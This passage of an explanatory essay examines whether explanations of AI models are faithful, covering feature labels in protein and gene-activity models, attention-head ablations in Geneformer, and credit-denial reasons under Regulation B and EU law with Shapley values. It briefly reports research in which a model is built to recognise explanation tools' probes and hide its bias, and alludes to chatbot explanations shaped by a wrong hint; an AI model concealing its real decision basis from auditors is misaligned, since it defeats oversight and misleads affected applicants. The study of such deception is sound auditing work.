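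Afolabi and colleagues already had the material to properly test whether doctors can recognise faithful explanations. They could have shown the physicians an unlabelled mix of explanations written with and without a wrong hint, and asked which answers had come from the medical evidence. To keep the physicians from relying on whether an answer was wrong, they could have used the 9 to 14 questions per model where a correct hint changed the answer, and compared those explanations with ones for answers the model got right without a hint.

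## Biologists: model parts matched to known biology

Biologists can check explanations against better evidence than was available to the physicians who rated chatbots' medical replies. They have databases of what thousands of proteins and genes do, and they can silence a gene in living cells to see what changes. They also tend to explain a model's internal parts rather than its individual outputs. A researcher finds a feature or an attention head that responds to something familiar, such as a binding site, and names the part after it.

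A label of this kind can imply three different claims. Suppose a researcher labels one feature in a model of gene activity "DNA repair".

| Claim | What it means for this feature | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The part correlates with the concept | The feature is most active on DNA repair genes | Compare it with a database |
| The model uses the part | Without the feature, the model's predictions about DNA repair genes change | Remove or amplify the feature and run the model |
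| The concept is causal in the cell | The genes behind the feature control other genes in the way the model's links suggest | Silence a gene in living cells |

Each claim needs its own test, because a model can carry information it doesn't use, and it can predict well from a correlation that has no causal role in the cell.

### Matching features to databases

Simon and Zou tested the first claim on a small version of ESM-2, a language model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. They scored the match between each feature and each Swiss-Prot concept with a measure called F1:

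$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision (P) is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the annotation. Recall (R) is the share of annotated regions that the feature detects. For example, 20 proteins might each contain one zinc finger, a small fold held together by a zinc atom. If a feature is active on 50 amino acids in these proteins, 40 of them inside zinc fingers, its precision is 0.8. If it is active somewhere in 15 of the 20 zinc fingers, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.77.

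Simon and Zou counted recall by region because many features are narrower than the database's categories. One feature responds to just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was active in all 45 of these enzymes in the test set, with no false positives, so its recall by region is 1. Because the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, its recall by amino acid would be 0.011.

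They accepted a match if F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The second set is important because 10,240 features and 433 concepts make over four million pairs in each layer, and some would match by luck. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a feature that activates on every zinc finger can pass even if nearly two-thirds of its activity is elsewhere. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but only the first was specific to that family. The other two responded to barrel-shaped proteins in general, so the family's name would be the wrong label for them.

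Errors in the database can also lower a good feature's score. One feature, which marks a position in a short motif called the Nudix box, was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot doesn't list the motif. Another database, InterPro, does list it for that protein, so the feature's activation was correct.

For models of gene activity, researchers usually run an enrichment test. They list the genes on which a feature is most active and count how many belong to a known group, such as a pathway. If a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes, a random list of 20 genes would include 0.2 of them on average. A list with five has 25 times the expected number, and the probability of getting five or more by chance is under two in a million. Researchers must then correct for the number of groups they tested.

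Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, ran this test on 82,525 features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity. About 52% matched at least one entry across five databases. Those features averaged nearly eight matches each, so giving such a feature a single name means choosing among several. Significant matches are also not hard to get. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, which studied a similar model called AIDO.Cell, found them for about 64% of autoencoder features but also for about 34% of the model's raw activations.

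### What disappeared when the weights were shuffled

To check whether ESM-2 had learned the concepts that its features matched, Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights within each set and trained new autoencoders on the scrambled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds still each matched a single type of amino acid. The researchers tried fewer autoencoder settings on the scrambled model (six per layer, against 20), but this is unlikely to explain a fall from as many as 2,548 matches in a layer to none.

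The autoencoder still found amino acid features in the scrambled network because those features describe the input, like the single-word features in randomised language models. A zinc finger depends on the arrangement of many amino acids, which the scrambled network evidently didn't represent in a form the autoencoder could find.

So the control shows that the matches depend on training. It also shows that this scoring method can give low scores, which makes a high score more informative. But it doesn't show that ESM-2 uses the features.

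The control also can't show that the label names the right concept. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together, rather than learning the physics of proteins. A feature might respond to a sequence shared by one family of related proteins, and match "zinc finger" because that family has zinc fingers. Shuffling the weights would destroy both that feature and one that represented zinc fingers in general. Testing the feature on zinc fingers from unrelated families would better distinguish the two.

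### Changing a feature in a protein model

Simon and Zou also tested whether some features affect ESM-2's predictions. Collagen-like proteins have a glycine at every third position, and three of the features respond to this repeat. The researchers gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later. When they raised the three features on the visible glycine alone, the model became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. Three other features, which respond to glycine anywhere, changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers raised them.

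This is good evidence for the second claim, because both sets of features respond to glycine and their labels correctly predicted different effects. But it covers only six features and a very simple pattern, which Simon and Zou chose because its effects were easy to measure. Raising a feature also shows only that the rest of the model responds to it. A researcher would have to remove the feature to find out whether a prediction depends on it.

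Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, did a similar experiment on a much larger, 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which supplies the input to a structure predictor called ESMFold. They found a feature that tracks how strongly amino acids repel water. Water-repelling amino acids tend to be buried inside a protein, so turning the feature down should expose more of the surface. Doing this for myoglobin raised the predicted surface area by 31.5%. The predicted structure also became more exposed when ESMFold still received the correct amino acid sequence, so the feature did not act only by changing the sequence. They tested this feature in only one protein, and they acknowledge that simpler methods might produce the same effect.

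### Geneformer's "regulatory" attention heads

Geneformer and another model, scGPT, were each trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million individual human cells. Biologists hope to use them to find which genes control which others. Much of this control comes from transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. Several research groups have treated a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one controls the other.

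Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested the attention links between genes against an experiment where biologists silenced genes one at a time in a leukaemia cell line. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention link to it and checked whether the top-ranked genes were the ones whose activity had changed. The attention weights scored 0.704, which is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't. Ranking genes by the correlation between their activity and the silenced gene's, which requires no model, scored 0.703.

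Simple statistics about single genes scored much higher, at 0.81 to 0.88. The best was variance, which measures how much a gene's activity differs from cell to cell. Genes that vary a lot are likely to change no matter which gene is silenced. A ranking by variance is almost the same for every silenced gene, so it contains no information about which gene controls which. Combining three such statistics raised the score to 0.895, and then adding the attention weights lowered it by 0.0004.

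The result held in a second cell type, retinal cells. Attention beat correlation there, by 0.747 to 0.658, but this is weak evidence of regulatory knowledge, because the gene statistics together reached 0.942 and adding attention raised that by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov had enough data to detect even a small contribution, with hundreds of thousands of gene pairs in the first cell type and millions in the second. This is the strongest part of the study, and it makes attention weights hard to defend as a map of gene regulation.

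The study's best-known result comes from removing attention heads. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each recovered known pairs of transcription factors and the genes they control, taken from the TRRUST database. If the top heads encode the model's information about gene regulation, removing them should lower the 0.704 score.

| Heads removed | Fall in score | Statistically significant? |
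|---|---|---|
| Best 10 at recovering known regulation | 0.0000 | No |
| Best 20 | 0.0003 | No |
| Best 50 | 0.0021 | No |
| Random 10 | 0.0029 | Yes |
| Random 20 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| Random 50 | 0.0002 | No |

Removing the best 50 heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. In *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a blog post about the study, Kendiukhov describes the "regulatory" heads as the most dispensable.

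### Why the head removals prove less than they seem to

These effects are tiny. A fall of 0.0071 means that about seven more pairs of genes in every thousand end up in the wrong order, and the gap between attention and variance is about 25 times larger. The damage from random removals also didn't grow steadily with the number of heads removed, since removing 50 did less damage than removing ten. The 20 random heads may have included one or two that mattered for this score. To compare "regulatory" heads with random ones, Kendiukhov would need many random draws of each size.

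The choice of outcome is a more serious problem. The experiment computes its score from Geneformer's attention weights, both before and after removing the heads, rather than from the model's predictions. It therefore tests whether the remaining attention weights still rank genes as well as before, not whether Geneformer needs the heads to predict what happens when a gene is silenced.

Some of the removals may have been unable to affect the score. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed it by exactly zero, and so did switching off the other main component of layers 13 to 15. Switching off that component in layer 8 lowered the score by 0.0053. This is probably because the score came from the attention weights in layer 13, which also scored 0.704 in the intact model. Information in Geneformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, so nothing removed after that point could have changed those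 weights. The match with known regulation peaks in layer 15, so many of the "regulatory" heads were probably also too late in the network to affect the score.

Another of Kendiukhov's measurements suggests that the model does use these heads. Replacing the attention patterns of the "regulatory" heads with uniform ones disturbed Geneformer's outputs 23 times as much as doing the same to an equal number of random heads. The outputs are the most direct evidence of what the model uses, and by that measure the "regulatory" heads matter more than random ones. Kendiukhov instead takes the result to mean that the interventions worked and the rest of the network made up for the loss. The heads may well help Geneformer predict hidden genes, the task it learned, without recording which gene controls which.

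Kendiukhov also points out that the study has no positive control, a case in which the same procedure recovers known regulation. Without one, a negative result could be due to the procedure. The paper argues that no such control exists at whole-genome scale, which is a fair defence but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

### Features that affect the right genes

The autoencoder study looked for the same knowledge in Geneformer's features. Kendiukhov chose 50 features with many database matches, set each one to zero in layer 11 and measured the change in the model's output. The change was usually larger for genes that fit the feature's label than for other genes, with a median ratio of 2.36. The ratio was above 2 for 30 of the 50 features and above 10 for six.

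Unlike the head removals, this experiment measured the model's own output, so it supports the second claim for Geneformer. However, the ratio can be high even when the effect is small. The highest ratio, 114.5, belongs to a feature for the control of cell differentiation. Removing it changed the output by 0.208 for matching genes and by only 0.002 for the rest, and dividing by such a small number produces a very large ratio. Removing a feature for the spindle, which pulls chromosomes apart when a cell divides, changed the output for its matching genes 13 times as much as removing the differentiation feature did for its own, but the spindle feature's ratio was only 7.6.

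Some of this specificity may also be built into the method. The labels come from the 20 genes on which each feature is most active, and setting a feature to zero changes the model's internal activity most at those genes. Even a feature with a poor label could therefore affect those genes more than others. A more convincing test would leave out the 20 genes and measure the effect on other genes that the label covers.

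The same experiment on scGPT found no specificity, with a median ratio of 0.98 and no feature above 2. This result is weak evidence about scGPT, because Kendiukhov no longer had the real activity values and gave the model a value of 1 for every gene instead.

To test whether the features follow regulation in real cells, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which one of 100 genes had been silenced, 48 of them genes for transcription factors. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases. But the features that changed matched the genes a transcription factor is known to control for only three of the 48 factors, or 6%. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

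One possible reason was that the autoencoder had been trained on a single cell type, in which many transcription factors do little. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of tissues, and five of the 48 factors passed. None of the original three was among them, so both counts may be close to what chance would produce. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer rather than in the autoencoder.

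That conclusion is plausible, but the test was hard to pass. On average, fewer than three features responded to each silenced gene, and Kendiukhov describes each feature by only 20 genes. The test used only 20 cells for each silenced gene, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets. A pass would also have been hard to interpret, because silencing a transcription factor changes its targets in the cell, so the input to Geneformer already contained the effect. A model that encoded only which genes tend to rise and fall together could have responded correctly.

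### Right about the model, wrong about the cell

Suppose gene C switches on genes A and B. In a sample of 100 cells, all three are active in 50 cells and inactive in the other 50. A model can therefore predict B perfectly from A. If one of the model's features carries this information, a researcher can correctly report that the feature links A with B, and that the model's predictions of B get worse without that feature. But if a biologist silences A in living cells, B stays active in the same 50 cells, because C is still switching it on.

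The first two claims are true here and the third is false. The model need not be faulty, because A does predict B in undisturbed cells. Geneformer and scGPT were trained on such cells, where the data would look much the same whether A controlled B or C controlled both. Kendiukhov suggests training future models on gene-silencing experiments, although the available datasets are far smaller.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features from one layer of a model and recorded which features in later layers changed. When both linked features had labels, they shared at least one database entry about 53% of the time. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance because there are thousands of possible entries. But the study started from features with unusually many labels, and some linked pairs shared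 more than 100 entries, so sharing at least one is an easy criterion to meet.

One of these links runs from a "DNA repair" feature in the first layer to a "DNA damage response" feature in the second. According to the paper, this reflects how a cell must detect DNA damage before repairing it, but the link runs in the opposite order. The direction of a link in the model doesn't show the order of events in the cell, because layers can only influence later layers. The link may correctly describe Geneformer's computation and still be misleading about biology.

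Kendiukhov compared the traced links with gene-silencing data and found that the links predicted the direction of change correctly 56.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time if increases and decreases were equally common. The links therefore give some information about how Geneformer computes its output, but they are of very little use for predicting what silencing a gene will do.

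Researchers who study only labelled features can also get a misleading picture of the model itself. In *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, Kendiukhov describes a later study that traced all 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer. Eight of the 20 most connected features matched no database entry. The earlier tracing had left out features like these because it began with well-labelled ones. Some of the unmatched features may represent uncatalogued biology, and others may be steps in the calculation with no biological meaning.

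### What other groups have found

A single author wrote all of these studies of Geneformer and scGPT, and several use the same data and code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. No other group appears to have repeated the removal of attention heads or the test on 48 transcription factors.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* independently supports the more positive findings. It examined Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation, and found features for biological signals and for technical ones, such as differences in how laboratories process cells. Changing the features reduced unwanted technical effects in the models' outputs while keeping the main biological signal. This supports the claim that such models use their features, but it doesn't test whether the features capture gene regulation.

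The negative findings have indirect support. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* cites work by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, who found that none of five such models predicted the effects of disturbing a gene better than simple linear methods did. If a model can't predict what happens when a gene is silenced, it is less surprising that nobody can find that knowledge inside it. Kendiukhov says it isn't yet clear from the evidence whether the models never learned gene regulation or learned it in a form these interpretability methods miss. The original papers on Geneformer and scGPT report better results, but mostly after further training on the task, which makes it hard to tell what the models had learned beforehand.

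### Turning labels into predictions

A label is most useful when it makes a testable prediction. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 protein features and then use each description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. Most descriptions therefore contained real information about when a feature is active, although they could still be wrong about why.

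Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, show how easily a description can be only partly right. They studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. For each of 141 features, they gave a language model five short stretches of protein and asked it to pick out the one on which the feature was inactive, a common test of whether a feature has a recognisable pattern. The language model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36% of the time, and 16 of the 17 features that passed the test with the language model also passed with the rule.

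The language model may therefore have been checking little more than whether the same amino acid kept appearing, the kind of pattern that survived in Simon and Zou's scrambled network. A feature could pass this check without reflecting anything the structure model had learned.

Jedryszek and Crook then split the description of each of the 17 features into two predictions. For "active on cysteines that bind zinc", the predictions are that the feature is active on cysteines and that those cysteines bind zinc more often than other cysteines do. It is essential to compare them with other cysteines rather than with all amino acids. If 1% of all amino acids in a dataset bound zinc but 10% of cysteines did, a feature that responded to every cysteine would look ten times enriched for zinc binding compared with all amino acids, but not enriched compared with cysteines.

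All 17 predictions about the amino acid were correct, as expected, because the language model was given the amino acids when it wrote the descriptions. Only 11 of the 16 testable predictions about context held. The successes include zinc features that were 6 to 13 times enriched even among histidines and cysteines, the amino acids that usually hold zinc. Another feature was active on the histidine in nine of the 23 copies of a motif found in enzymes called kinases, and on no other histidine in the proteins that contain the motif. The five failures may have occurred because the description named the wrong context or the database had too few examples, so they don't show that the features are meaningless.

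Jedryszek and Crook studied only one layer of one model. They matched each description to a database category by hand, although they did so before calculating any results. They state that enrichment shows only an association with biology, and that an intervention is needed to find out whether the model uses a feature.

For the second claim, a researcher could write down in advance which outputs should change when a feature is removed, including outputs for genes or proteins that weren't used to choose the label. The glycine experiment comes close to this, because the label predicted an effect at a position the researchers hadn't altered. Simulated data can provide another check, because the variables that generated the data are known and labels can be compared with them. Schuster (2025) tested autoencoders on simulated gene-activity data in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression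 latent variable models?*

Testing the third claim requires predictions that correlation can't make. Biologists could pick pairs of genes whose activity correlates equally with a third gene's, but where silencing experiments have shown that only one of the pair affects the third. For each pair, the researcher would give the model an undisturbed cell, remove each of the two genes from the input in turn and compare the predicted effects on the third. A model that had learned only which genes are active together should predict similar effects for both. Variance, the statistic that easily beat attention, couldn't distinguish them either, because it gives the third gene the same score whichever gene is removed.

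## Credit: reasons that must be the model's own

A lender who gives a refused applicant the wrong reason may have broken the law. The United States and the European Union both give people some right to the reasons behind a credit decision, and a reason the model didn't use is false, even if it sounds sensible. A false reason can also harm the applicant, who might save for a year after being told their savings were too low, then be refused again because the model doesn't use savings.

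### What a US lender has to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Congress expected this requirement to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their finances, and false reasons defeat both purposes.

Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, so a letter that says only that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on the regulation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of it, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and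 may not leave out any that was a principal reason. In one of the comment's examples, a lender who refused someone because of the age of their car must disclose that reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

So a lender can't replace a true but puzzling reason with a plausible one. The rule covers only which inputs the decision depended on. The lender can simply list "length of residence", for example, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. According to the comment, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

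Human decisions have to meet the same standard. If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If an application passes computer scoring and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, however low some parts of the score were. If the score was borderline and the officer's review led to the refusal, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

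In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied these rules to machine learning. Lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model is no defence. According to a footnote, methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for some models. A second CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), dealt with the regulation's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. An official comment on those forms had already barred lenders from ticking the closest listed reason when the real one is missing.

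The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau gives general reasons, mainly that it now wants to issue guidance only where that guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It doesn't identify a fault in either circular, and it describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final. It also announces that it is cutting back enforcement.

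US lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons, a duty that never depended on the circulars. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to the notices. The largest removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October. Even without a circular, a careful lender will validate the software that picks the reasons, because there is no other way to know that they are accurate.

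Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This should help people whose records are wrong, but it won't do much for others, because a list of several hundred inputs doesn't show which ones led to the refusal.

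### A phone contract in Austria

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this means for credit scores. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score indicating that her credit was very good and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

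The Vienna court handling her case took this as a clear sign that the explanation didn't match the facts. It could notice the problem only because the explanation implied the opposite result. If the agency had sent CK a bad score with the same account of equal weighting, neither she nor the court would have had much reason to doubt the explanation.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its system. But a complicated formula or a description of every step doesn't count as an explanation, because most people couldn't follow it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. Anyone with access to the model can test this kind of counterfactual explanation.

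CK herself has no such access. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended letting her check the explanation by giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court worried that companies could supply false information if there was no way to check it. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. When a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. So although CK has a right to a faithful explanation, she may have to rely on a judge to check that the one she gets is faithful.

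### One applicant, two sets of reasons

Lenders with complex models often pick reasons using Shapley values. The two common ways to calculate these values can give different reasons for the same decision by the same model.

Suppose a model's score is just the applicant's income, x₁, and the model doesn't use savings, x₂. Both are on a standard scale, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Their correlation is 0.8, because people with high incomes tend to save more. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gets a score of 1, and the average score is 0. The Shapley values divide this difference of 1 between income and savings.

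The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected score, and averages the results over every possible order. With two inputs there are two orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2) - v(2)]$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[v(2) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(1,2) - v(1)]$$

Here φ₁ is the credit for income, φ₂ is the credit for savings, and v is the expected score when only the inputs in the brackets are known. With nothing known, the expected score is the average, so v(∅) = 0. Once income is known, the score is certain, so v(1) and v(1,2) are both 1. The two methods differ only on v(2), the expected score when only savings are known.

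The interventional method sets savings to 1 and draws income from the whole population, as if the two were unrelated. Average income is 0, so v(2) = 0. The observational method draws income only from people whose savings really are 1. Their average income is 0.8 (assuming the data are normally distributed), so v(2) = 0.8.

| Method | v(2) | Credit for income | Credit for savings |
|---|---|---|---|
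| Interventional | 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Observational | 0.8 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 | ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4 |

The observational method gives savings 40% of the credit for a score that doesn't depend on savings. In general, the share given to savings is half the correlation between savings and income, so if the two were perfectly correlated, each would get half the credit.

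For an applicant one standard deviation below average on both income and savings, the interventional values are −1 for income and 0 for savings, while the observational values are −0.6 and −0.4. If this person is refused, a letter based on the observational values would give low savings as the second reason. A loan officer would find that reason sensible, but it is false under Regulation B because the model didn't score savings. Raising the applicant's savings to the average and changing nothing else would leave their score at −1, while raising their income to the average would bring it to 0.

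The observational values also depend on which unused columns are in the lender's data. If someone deletes the savings column, income gets all the credit, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

### The regulation's own method

The CFPB's comment accepts several ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. For a simple scorecard, where the total is a sum of points, this gives the same ranking as the interventional Shapley values. For a linear model, the interventional value of input i is

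$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where β_i is the input's weight, x_i is the applicant's value and μ_i is the average. That is the applicant's shortfall in points with the sign reversed. A factor with no weight can't have a shortfall, so it can never appear in the letter.

In another accepted method, the lender compares the applicant with people whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. This can change the order of the reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If the averages for all applicants are 35 and 50, the shortfalls are 15 and 20, and payment history comes first. If the averages for people who barely passed are 34 and 40, the shortfalls are 14 and 10, and income comes first. Both rankings are true of the model, but they use different baselines, as deletion tests do when they use different fills. The regulation lets the lender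 choose between the methods, but under either one the lender can't cite a factor that the model didn't score.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about which kind of Shapley value is correct. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model because they always give zero to an input the model ignores. Observational values follow the correlations among the inputs, which makes them true to the data.

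Chen and colleagues gave a real example of the savings problem. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, which had an interventional value of zero. When they added body mass index to the inputs for the observational method, it received credit and the other inputs received less.

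They argued that interventional values are the right choice for loans and tested this on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. For each ranking, they then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

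Moving a feature to its average changes a linear model's output by exactly that feature's interventional value, so ranking features by interventional value amounts to ranking them by how much this changes the output. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition more than it tests it. Its features also include age, which no applicant can change.

In the second example, from cancer research, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a type of model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the model did not use. This suits a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, who uses the model only to learn about the disease.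 With a different type of model, which shares weight among correlated genes, interventional values spread credit in a similar way.

Both kinds of value are useful in credit. If ethnic group membership replaced savings in the worked example, the observational value would still be 0.4. This would alert an investigator that a score based only on income is also related to ethnicity. Chen and colleagues point out this use and add that checking the correlations directly can also find such proxies. But it would be false to give ethnicity as a reason in a letter to the applicant, because the score uses only income.

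*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third method, which assigns credit based on what would happen to the other inputs if someone changed one of them. If income determines savings, giving a person more savings doesn't raise their income, so savings get zero credit. Suppose the second input is education instead, and its effect on income accounts for the whole correlation of 0.8. Education then gets 0.4, because more of it would lead to a higher income and so to a higher score. This could be useful advice, although the model doesn't use education in its score. The method also needs a causal diagram of applicants' lives, which lenders rarely have.

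*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial, and it puts several researchers on the opposite side from the one Chen and colleagues assigned them. A lender buying software that produces "Shapley values" should ask how it calculates v(2), because the name doesn't specify the method.

### Hiding a biased model

Interventional values have a weakness too. They mix one applicant's details with other people's, which can create a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. This is harmless in a linear model. A more flexible model may behave strangely on such an applicant, because its training data included none, and the explanation will include that behaviour.

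In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools. These tools work by running a model on many altered copies of a case. Slack and colleagues built a model that recognised the altered copies and applied a harmless rule to them, but used a biased rule for real people. The tools therefore reported harmless reasons for biased decisions.

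Someone had to build that model to deceive, so the result isn't evidence that lenders' explanations are usually false. It still means a regulator can't clear a model because its attributions look harmless. A better check is to take real applications, change only the applicant's recorded sex, and compare the decisions. The altered applications remain realistic, so a detector would have trouble spotting them. But the check wouldn't find a model that discriminates through a proxy, such as a type of job held mostly by women.

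### Checking the direction of each reason

In the worked example, both sets of values pass the credit analyst's usual check on direction, since neither shows higher income or savings counting against anyone. The check therefore can't show which set describes the model.

It can also approve a model that it ought to catch. Suppose a second model calculates its score as 1.25 times income minus 0.25 times savings. Of two people with the same income, it gives the lower score to the one who has saved more. Models trained on closely correlated inputs do sometimes end up with odd weights like this. For the applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the values are:

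| Model | Interventional (income, savings) | Observational (income, savings) |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 1.25 × income − 0.25 × savings | 1.25, −0.25 | 0.65, 0.35 |

For the second model, knowing only savings gives an expected score of 1.25 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.75, and knowing only income gives 1.25 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.05. The observational credit for savings is therefore ½(0.75) + ½(1 − 1.05) = 0.35. An analyst who sees that figure will conclude that the model rewards saving. An analyst who sees the interventional value of −0.25 would rightly object to the model.

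Lenders can instead build the expected directions into the model. A monotonicity constraint prevents the score from moving the wrong way as an input rises, even if the training data show the opposite trend. This uses analysts' knowledge well because it changes the model itself, regardless of how anyone explains it. But the constraint doesn't show which inputs mattered most for a particular applicant, so the lender still needs a faithful way to choose the reasons.

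### Testing the tools that lenders buy

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, tested such tools on a large scale with researchers at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) covers tools from seven companies and a set of open-source ones. The researchers used them all to explain the same credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data were real US credit records from 2009 to 2017.

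The researchers judged the tools on three criteria. Fidelity was how reliably a tool identified features that relate to a model's predictions. Consistency was how far different tools identified the same features. Usability was whether the information was useful for a task, such as helping an applicant improve their chances of approval. Some tools provided relevant information about the models, including for the notices that refused applicants receive, but no tool or approach was best at every task. Lenders therefore have to test a tool on their own model and for the intended purpose, rather than rely on the tool's general reputation.

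The worked example shows why the three criteria need separate tests. Savings "relate to" the income-only model's score in that people with more savings score higher, so a loose test of fidelity might accept savings as a reason. A strict test would change only savings and show that the score stays the same. Two observational tools would both incorrectly list savings as a reason, so consistency doesn't establish fidelity. Advice to save more would fail on usability because it wouldn't raise the applicant's score.

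None of the three definitions depends on whether a credit expert finds the explanation convincing. Usability for fair lending meant whether a tool helped find a less discriminatory alternative model, according to a workshop paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. That is a measured result, not an opinion. Regulation B has since dropped the effects test, which had given lenders one reason to look for such models.

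The data provider also required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions, so the companies had only basic information about those inputs. Blattner and Spiess note that this limited the companies' use of domain knowledge when they built their own models. The restriction makes the study less like work in a bank, where analysts can read the labels, and the study does not show how often an analyst would have approved of an unfaithful explanation.

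### Domain knowledge in peer-to-peer lending

In a 2022 experiment, *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance*, Dikmen and Burns had participants with no expertise in lending choose loans to invest in on a simulated peer-to-peer site with an AI assistant. Some participants also received domain knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as important. They trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong, but their investments did no better overall.

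This suggests that knowledge of lending can help people reject bad advice. It doesn't show that such knowledge helps them recognise a faithful explanation, because someone can see that a loan is too risky without knowing why the assistant recommended it. The participants also weren't credit analysts. They had just read a few expert tips, and people with years of experience may respond differently.

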